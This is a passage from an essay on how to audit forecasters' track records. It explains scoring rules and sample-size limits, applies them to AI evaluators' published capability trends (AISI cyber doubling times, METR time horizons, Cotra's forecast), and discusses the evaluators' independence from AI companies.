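In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extracted 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed only in words. They could translate the wording of 2,013 into probabilities, and these forecasts again showed good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The other 1,609 (44%) were worded too imprecisely to score. Even if those all counted as 50% forecasts, the whole set would have been much better than several kinds of guesswork.

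*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of this research and reaches the same conclusions about accuracy and underconfidence. It also finds that much of the accuracy is lost if readers interpret words such as "likely" in their own way. An auditor who converts these words to probabilities using the agency's own scale therefore measures what the analysts knew, which may be more than readers learned from the forecasts.

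Other officials have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. These were quick answers to a survey at military colleges, mostly about current facts, whereas the Canadian forecasts were about the analysts' own subjects and had been reviewed by managers. This contrast is a reason to audit what an evaluator publishes, since quizzing its staff could give a very different result.

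### Whether the Canadian forecasts were easy

In the best-known earlier study, Tetlock found that political experts were overconfident. Even the best explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadians. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned against reading much into the difference, calling such contrasts "apple-orange comparisons". Tetlock's experts often forecast five or more years ahead and answered anonymously, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year and the analysts had to defend them to their managers. In a later tournament with similarly short deadlines, Tetlock and Mellers' best teams scored about as well as the Canadians.

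Tetlock and Mellers also suspected, as Smith had of the American estimates, that the questions were easy. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts had been certain or nearly certain, and right. Mandel and Barnes had asked experts to rate each forecast's difficulty, but only after the events. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date. If none occurs, a rater may call the question easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer.

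Mandel and Barnes tested this suspicion in their 2017 study. Key judgments were as accurate as the rest, although they should have been less accurate if easy questions explained the good results. Forecasts at 5% or below and at 95% or above, which analysts presumably found easiest, separated events that happened from those that did not less well than the other forecasts did. Both findings make it less likely that easy questions explain the results, but they do not show how well anyone else would have done on the same questions.

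### Analysts against a prediction market

American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, where staff used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. The price of a share served as the crowd's estimate of that event's probability. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them on the market as questions. Five experienced analysts read the reports and inferred probabilities from the wording, as in Lehner and colleagues' earlier study.

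The market's probabilities were on average 30 percentage points away from the outcome, and those implied by the reports were 42 points away. Stastny and Lehner used the unsquared gap because it is easy to understand, but squared errors gave the same result. Traders had access to later news, since the questions went up at least 13 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead over the reports was no larger when the delay was longer, and the market was still more accurate when the readers took recent events into account.

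Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the study had not really measured the reports. Each reader had written down a personal forecast before estimating what the report implied, and the two were strongly correlated. Readers whose own forecasts were accurate also found accurate forecasts in the reports. Mandel calculated Brier scores for every stage:

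| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report as readers interpreted it, allowing for later news | 0.238 |
| Report as readers interpreted it | 0.252 |

Individual readers did about as well as the market without help from a crowd. Their small lead after reading the reports could be due to chance.

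Mandel's correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two forecasts of the same events will usually be correlated even if neither influenced the other. But the market beat other people's interpretations of the reports, which doesn't show that it beat the analysts who wrote them. Those interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader. Some of what the analysts knew may also have been lost in the wording, as Mandel and Irwin found in Canada. Most of this dispute would have been avoided if the analysts had recorded their own probabilities.

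### Comparing a score with a simple rival

Neither side in that dispute compared the market with a simple forecaster. In Stastny and Lehner's calibration results, only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who knew nothing about any particular event and gave each one an 18% chance would have scored 0.149. If we treat each forecast as the midpoint of its group in those results, the market scores roughly 0.14 and the reports roughly 0.22. By this rough measure, the market did only slightly better than the simple forecaster, and the reports did worse. Mandel's scores are not directly comparable with these, because they count a question once for every reader who answered it.

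Nobody knew in advance that 18% of the events would happen. But someone who guessed that most events in intelligence reports do not happen, and gave each one a 25% chance, would have scored 0.153. The market's forecasts did contain information, since all six events with forecasts above 80% happened. They lost most of that advantage because the forecasts for events that did not happen were too high.

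A rival forecast like this is called a baseline, and a score means little without one. The usual way to express the comparison is a skill score, 1 − B/B₀, where B is the forecaster's Brier score and B₀ is the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who matches the baseline and negative for one who does worse. The Canadian analysts' skill score was 1 − 0.074/0.240, or 0.69, against a baseline that gave every event a probability equal to the overall share of events that happened.

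*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* shows that experts can do much worse than a simple baseline, even when forecasting work they know far better than any outsider. On average, the researchers running the trials gave them a 72% chance of finishing on time, but 13% did. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.52. They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, and 0.14 by using the actual rate.

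The baseline should be something people could have used at the time. For yes-or-no claims, it could be the share of similar claims that came true the year before. For a quantity that is growing steadily, it could be the latest trend, extended without any judgment. An evaluator whose forecasts are only as accurate as this trend may still be useful for measuring it, but its experts' judgment has not improved the forecasts.

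### Scoring a range

Many of the most useful predictions are about quantities, such as the number of hospital admissions next month. Forecasters usually give a range and the chance that it will contain the outcome. Checking only how often the outcome lands inside would reward ranges so wide that they are useless, so the interval score also penalises width. For a range from l to u with a stated chance of 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

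IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

and just the width, u − l, if y is inside. Lower is better.

Suppose an evaluator predicts in January, with 80% confidence, that by December the best model will complete cyber tasks of 10 to 30 hours. The true figure is 36 hours. The range is 20 hours wide and missed by 6, and α is 0.2, which makes the multiplier (2/α) 10, so the score is 20 + 10 × 6 = 80. A range of 10 to 45 hours would have scored 35. If the evaluator had given the original range with 90% confidence, the multiplier would have been 20 and the score 140, because the penalty for a miss increases with the stated confidence.

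Forecasters often give several ranges and a median, m. The weighted interval score combines K ranges into one number:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½)

If the evaluator had also given a median of 20 hours and a 50% range of 15 to 25 hours, that range would score 10 + 4 × 11 = 54. The total score would be (8 + 0.25 × 54 + 0.1 × 80) / 2.5, or 11.8 hours. The score is in the same units as the prediction, and if a forecaster gives only a median, it equals the size of the error.

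When a quantity keeps doubling, the auditor should also score the logarithms of the predicted and actual values. A forecast of 2 hours when the actual value is 1 hour is wrong by the same factor as a forecast of 80 hours when the actual value is 40, but the second error is 40 times as large in hours. A score in hours would therefore depend almost entirely on the most recent predictions.

### England's medium-term projections

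British modellers used these measures to check their own work. From 2020, teams produced regular projections of Covid hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths for the next four to six weeks. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) evaluated those for England from November 2021 to December 2022 in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*. Like SPI-M-O's other projections, these were not meant as forecasts, but Manley and colleagues thought the difference hardly mattered because England had almost no legal Covid restrictions in the period.

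Each team submitted a range of outcomes, and officials and academics combined these ranges, giving every model equal weight. Manley and colleagues calculated the average error of the central estimate, the weighted interval score in ordinary and logarithmic form, and how often the 50% and 90% ranges contained the outcome. They also measured how wide the ranges were and whether the central estimates were too high or too low.

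The combination was often not the best model in a given week, but Manley and colleagues found that no single model consistently beat it. Models that represented how the virus spreads did better at the peaks than models that only extended recent data, but worse as cases approached a low point. Since nobody could be sure which kind of week was coming, the combination was a safer choice than any one model.

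For hospital admissions, the combined forecast's ranges also came closest overall to containing the outcome as often as they should. The models with the narrowest ranges missed it most often. Averaging widens the range when models disagree. If one team expects 1,000 admissions a day and another expects 2,000, the combined range has to allow for both.

The combination did worst in January 2022, during the first Omicron wave, even though the modellers were then so uncertain that they looked only two weeks ahead. SPI-M-O's December projections had also overestimated that wave. Scored in ordinary numbers, the projections did worst around the peaks. On the logarithmic score, they also did badly at the low points, where an error of a few hundred admissions is a large share of the total.

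All the models tended to predict too many admissions, especially around the peaks, so combining them could not remove the error. AI evaluators would have the same problem if they all extended the same trend, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they were right.

Manley and colleagues included a representative from each modelling team, so they were evaluating their own teams' work. They compared the combined projections with those of the individual models, which does not show whether the combination or any of the models was better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that admissions would stay at their latest level. The projections came out regularly for more than a year but covered only four waves. Projections from neighbouring weeks shared most of their data and errors, so the evaluation provided fewer independent tests than the number of projections suggests.

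### When some predictions matter more than others

An average score gives every claim equal weight. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an analyst who was wrong only once, but missed the start of World War III, should not expect praise. Suppose an evaluator makes nine routine claims at 90%, and all of them come true. It also gives a disaster a 5% chance, and the disaster happens. Its Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.9025) / 10 = 0.099, which looks excellent.

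The auditor can give important claims more weight by multiplying each squared error by its claim's weight and dividing the sum by the total weight. If the disaster counts ten times as much as a routine claim, the score becomes (0.09 + 9.025) / 19 = 0.48, worse than always saying 50%. Someone other than the evaluator should set the weights when the claims are logged, because if the auditor set them afterwards, whatever had gone wrong would seem the most important.

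It is tempting to go further and penalise a missed disaster more than a false alarm, since it usually does more harm. But this would reward exaggeration. If an error counts k times as much when the event happens, a forecaster who believes the chance is p gets the best expected score by stating

f = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 9, someone who believes that a disaster has a 10% chance gets the best expected score by saying 50%. This rewards forecasters for misleading readers who take the figure at face value. It is better to give a claim the same weight whether or not it comes true, and to report missed disasters and false alarms separately. Ministers can then decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed disaster.

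### How many predictions an audit needs

Luck has a large effect on short records. A perfectly calibrated evaluator that makes 20 independent claims at 80% confidence will get 16 right on average, and between 13 and 19 right about 96% of the time. With 19 right its Brier score would be 0.07, and with 13 right it would be 0.25, the same as if it had always said 50%. The evaluator could therefore look excellent one year and useless the next without any change in its judgment.

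An auditor can also miss overconfidence when the record is short. Suppose another evaluator's 80% claims come true only 60% of the time. It would still get 13 to 19 out of 20 right about 42% of the time. With 100 claims, a calibrated evaluator would nearly always get between 72 and 88 right, and the overconfident one would land in that range less than 1% of the time.

Dividing the claims into groups makes the problem worse. In Stastny and Lehner's study, only five of the forecasts implied by the reports were above 80%, and three of those events happened. If such events happen 90% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that three or fewer out of five would happen, so this result doesn't prove overconfidence. The study's stronger evidence was that only one of the 29 forecasts in the group around 30% came true.

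These calculations assume that the claims are independent, but an AI evaluator's claims seldom are. If an evaluator predicts for each of 20 tests that no model will pass by December, one unexpectedly strong model could prove most of the predictions wrong. By a standard approximation, n claims are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between their outcomes. With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent claims.

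An evaluator with only a handful of resolved claims a year should publish the claims and their outcomes, and mark any score as provisional. Nobody should use such scores to rank evaluators or set their budgets. The auditor can combine claims from several years if the evaluator's methods have not changed too much, and can show the range of results that luck alone would produce.

The evaluator can also make more predictions that resolve quickly. Before each test, its staff could record the score they expect and a range, which would produce dozens of results a year with little extra work. If staff at another institute predicted the same scores, the auditor could compare the two on identical questions, which would remove some of the effect of luck. Repeated failure to predict test scores would be a reason to doubt the staff's predictions of real harm, though success would not prove that they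 can predict it.

Short-term predictions cannot replace evidence about rare disasters. Suppose an evaluator gives each of 50 model releases a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and none occurs. If the evaluator is right and the releases are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents is about 61%. If the real risk is 5% per release, the chance is still about 8%. Even after several years without an incident, the auditor could not confidently rule out that the evaluator had underestimated the risk fivefold.

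## Testing the method on AI evaluators' published estimates

A few of AI evaluators' published estimates are precise enough to check. AISI has estimated how fast AI is getting better at hacking, METR has done the same for software work, and Ajeya Cotra has forecast where METR's measure would stand at the end of 2026. Anyone choosing these estimates in December 2026 already knew roughly how they had turned out, so they are not a fair sample of what evaluators publish. They are still enough to test the method and see where it runs into problems.

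### AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI tests models on a set of self-contained hacking exercises. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon at 80% success, then calculates the doubling time from the growth of the best models' horizons.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, though it allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. It keeps the lower limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

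AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months by February 2026. The first estimate describes growth from early 2023 to mid-2025, while the second covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering first appeared. Part of the difference may therefore come from the choice of period. In spring 2026, AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend implied.

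A rough calculation shows how much better. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then t months later it will be

h = 16 × 2^(t/d) minutes

AISI first reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026, seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. The table shows the horizon each rate implies for that month, and when the horizon would reach eight hours. It includes 4.1 and 5.0 months because when AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out one model at a time, the results all fell between those two figures.

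| Doubling time | Horizon in April 2026 | Horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 29 minutes | Around the end of 2028 |
| 5.0 months | 42 minutes | October 2027 |
| 4.7 months | 45 minutes | August 2027 |
| 4.1 months | 52 minutes | Mid-2027 |

The six longest tasks in AISI's set take experts eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

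The 16-minute starting point is only illustrative. AISI published it to explain how to read a time horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may lie above or below the fitted curve. But at the 4.7-month doubling rate, the horizon would reach eight hours by April only if it had been at least 171 minutes in September, more than ten times the published figure.

AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months did not help either. It shows that the February estimate did not depend on any single model, but it does not account for a change in the pace of progress. A minister who read it as a forecast range would have expected a horizon of 42 to 52 minutes.

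The auditor cannot say how large the miss was, because the test had reached its ceiling. Six tasks are also too few to establish that Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of eight hours or more. If it could solve only 70% of all tasks of that length, there would still be a 12% chance that it could solve all six of AISI's. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a faster trend.

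The AI Security Institute (AISI) made its projection conditional on the set of tasks and the token limit, and both conditions held. Continued progress at the past rate was an assumption rather than a condition, so the projection can still be scored even though that assumption failed. Both curves are recorded as too slow, along with AISI's warning that it was not making a prediction. AISI also called the eight-month figure an upper bound when it published it. Faster growth is consistent with an upper bound, but a company that planned its defences around eight months would still have been unprepared.

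AISI had also checked its February estimate against METR's results for software tasks, which implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement was weaker support than it looked because the two organisations use the same method on many of the same models, so the same jump was likely to surprise both.

### The network that AISI expected to last

By December 2026 AISI had built a much harder test, Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. In April, the best result had been Mythos Preview's success against The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber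 test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

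Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The admission is unusually frank, but AISI made it only after seeing the result, and "a lot longer" has no date or probability. An auditor could record it only as evidence that AISI was surprised. If, on the day it finished the network, AISI had recorded a 70% chance that no model would solve it before July 2027, the auditor could have scored the miss. The staff who spent five months building the network presumably had a similar estimate in mind.

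AISI disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it had intended, so the network they broke into was somewhat easier than the one AISI had designed. Strictly, a forecast about the network as designed would remain open until AISI corrected the error and reran the test. AISI also deliberately ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off and nobody defending the network (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Neither choice affects a forecast about this test, but both limit what the result implies for real companies.

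Twelve successes in 12 runs put the model's success rate on this network at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. The headline results on Zero Energy also jumped from no successes to success in every run, which makes forecasting difficult. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 had succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six, so AISI could anticipate the next result.

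### METR's time horizons

METR's record goes back further. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced its measure, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at around 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives a horizon of 12 hours by November 2026, while doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace since 2024, gives 49 hours.

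METR published its latest measurement on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. That day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

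If a working week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of more than three, and the four-month trend was slightly too high. METR's remark about a possible speed-up therefore turned out to be a better guide than its headline figure. An auditor can't give METR full credit for both, but could have scored the remark if METR had stated in 2025 how likely a speed-up was.

One of METR's longer-range projections is still unresolved. By extending the seven-month doubling trend, METR estimated that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of work, in 2030. About nine months after the paper, one of its main authors wrote in an article for METR that this date and the long-run trend were the most important numbers to get right, and that the paper had done well on them. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would pass 167 hours in the summer of 2027.

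The new tasks also produced results that a doubling time doesn't measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A correct forecast of the time horizon could therefore still mislead a reader who assumed it covered every kind of work.

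### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Planned Obsolescence explains how Cotra arrived at January's median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The longest horizon measured at the time of the forecast was 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end, and Cotra added a little in case the recent, faster pace continued. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40.

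Within weeks, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra judged the January forecast too conservative and instead guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure them.

As of early December, the January forecast looks better than Cotra judged it to be in March. Forty hours is well above the median but right at the edge of the range, and outcomes should land above such a range one time in five even for a well-calibrated forecaster. The March guess looks worse, since it was at least 2.5 times too high, while the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7. An auditor who had accepted Cotra's verdict in March would have recorded a larger failure than actually occurred. The deadline is still weeks away, and a single new model could change both results.

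Simply extrapolating a trend would have done about as well as Cotra's forecast, or better. Thirteen months of growth from 4 hours 49 minutes gives 46 hours with a four-month doubling time and 17 hours with a seven-month one. Cotra's forecast lay between the two, and the faster trend was closer to what happened. But it was hard to know in January 2026 which trend to extend.

### How far METR's figures can support a score

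The outcome in this case is itself an estimate. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that held the record in January, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author who wrote about the measure's limits did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR also first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and then corrected it to about 12, so a forecast of 13 hours that was too low one month would have been too high the next.

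METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual models' horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An auditor should therefore put more weight on forecasts of the growth rate than of a particular model's horizon.

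The same growth rate may also reflect different amounts of improvement at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of cyber tasks, a model starting at 16 minutes could reach 30 with little real improvement, but that would not explain how Mythos Preview reached 8 hours.

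Horizons at 80% success, which AISI uses, are even harder to estimate. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* concluded that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too long, because tasks that take people the same time vary so much in difficulty for AI. METR staff replied that their method already accounts for most of this variation. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got figures about twice as long as METR's. Because these estimates differ so much, a log entry has to name the calculation method as well as the success rate.

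### How outside forecasters did

Other people's forecasts can serve as a baseline for the evaluators' estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior and had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The benchmarks' starting scores in the table include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

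| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
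| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points, while assuming no change would have been off by 30. The group clearly had some ability to predict the scores, though forecasters who answered before o3 came out had less information than those who answered later.

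The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could resolve that question. Three events are far too few to judge anyone, but the largest error was on weapons, where many respondents had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help.

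The biggest miss among the benchmarks was on Cybench, where people outside the institutes also underestimated progress in hacking, a year before Mythos Preview surprised AISI. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Because outsiders underestimated progress too, AISI's error counts less against the institute in particular. But the two groups answered different questions, so their errors don't show which group forecasts better.

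Forecasters' grades of their own predictions are a rarer kind of evidence. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Its worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%.

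The group had to make choices that an auditor would want settled in advance. It averaged over categories, which gave 65%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it did not want that subject to dominate. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Coding time horizons were running at 66% of the pace on the graph the group originally published, but that graph contained an error. They were running at 104% of the pace on the model's intended path. The group reported all of these figures, which few forecasters do, so readers can choose for themselves.

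The grade may also soon be out of date. METR's assessment of Anthropic in early November 2026 found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets this pace as several months ahead of the scenario. METR's latest time horizon, about one week, does not support that interpretation. On one version of the scenario's path, models would complete three-week tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026.

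### Whether the errors run in one direction

The evaluators' trend estimates were all too slow. Another forecast, of how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, was also too slow. The forecasters had expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that it was probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

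A plausible reason for this pattern is that a curve fitted to several years of data gives a rate between the old pace and the new one, so the estimate lags when growth speeds up. A speed-up is also hard to detect in the data. In the reanalysis that disputed METR's 80% figures, steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fitted past results equally well, but steady growth implied a one-month horizon in September 2028 and accelerating growth implied one in November 2027. AISI's token limit and simple tools add to the problem because they lower the measured abilities of the newest models most.

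But forecasters also overestimated progress. Scores on SWE-bench Verified came in below both the survey's median forecast and the *AI 2027* scenario. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, overestimated nearly every benchmark in it and then underestimated the time horizon a year later. The direction of the error may depend on the type of question. SWE-bench scores were already above 70% when people made their forecasts, and many assumed that the remaining problems would be solved quickly. A time horizon or a company's revenue has no maximum, so a forecast can be too low by any multiple.

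Several of the misses involve the same models, so they are not many separate pieces of evidence. Two models exceeded both of AISI's trends, and GPT-6 Astra appears in the results for Zero Energy, for METR's measure and for tasks without written reasoning. One year of unusually fast progress could have produced all the misses, even if evaluators had no lasting tendency to underestimate. Every claim in the sample is about how capable models would become, and none is about harm, so the sample offers no evidence on whether evaluators are right when they call a model safe enough to release.

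The sample establishes only that AISI's published range was far too narrow for anyone planning ahead, and that the tests at both AISI and METR ran short of difficult tasks before an auditor could measure how wrong the trends were. Future log entries should therefore state what will count as the outcome if a model reaches the limit of what the test can measure. The sample does not justify multiplying the next estimate by a correction factor. Cotra made that kind of adjustment in March, after a single surprising model, and by November the adjusted forecast was further from METR's figure than the original.

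## Who should run the audit and what they need to see

Anyone can score a trend from published figures, but checking an evaluator's judgment about risk may require evidence that an AI company keeps secret. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of a METR report on the company. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). An auditor of METR's record would need the same document and would have less standing than a parliamentary committee to ask for it.

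An evaluator that depends on an AI company may slant its predictions before anyone records them, and an auditor who depends on the evaluator may slant the scores. The same questions apply to both relationships: who pays, who makes the appointment, whether staff move between the two sides, who chooses what to examine, who controls the evidence, and who can change or block what is published.

### How far evaluators depend on AI companies

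METR relies mainly on donations. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. But the companies give it large numbers of free tokens, which it uses for tests, research and engineering.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens is not financially independent, because tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI non-profits that is itself funded mainly by investors in Anthropic. Coefficient paid for a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof. The tokens look like the more serious problem, because a company could cut them off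 in a day, while a donor two steps away has no obvious way to influence a finding.

Personal ties are harder to measure. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Apollo Research describes its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Disclosure helps readers decide how far to discount a finding, but it does not remove the tie. Governments have a similar problem. When the chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency, resigned in 2026, Byrne asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and major technology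 companies.

The companies also choose who evaluates them and which models to hand over. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The three produced without a company's involvement all covered Chinese models. Even a government institute with its own budget needs permission to test a company's model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

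Gyges's remaining objections are that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Both are fair reasons not to call METR a regulator, but they are weaker evidence that its findings are biased. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two months after Gyges wrote, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to volunteer.

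A track-record audit could test for bias more directly than arguing about an evaluator's friendships and funding. If the evaluator's risk estimates are too low for companies that give it access but accurate for those that don't, something is wrong, even if it has a strict conflict-of-interest policy. Fifteen reports are too few for that comparison, particularly when every model in the smaller group comes from one country.

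### What METR saw at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly in 2026. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR had ten working days to test it, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview (METR, 2026). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

In October, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team would get the same kind of access as employees, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The six team members got company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to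 Internal AI Tools* (2026). The French press emphasised that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic did keep the right to require redactions.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, showed the effect of that right. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and it had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

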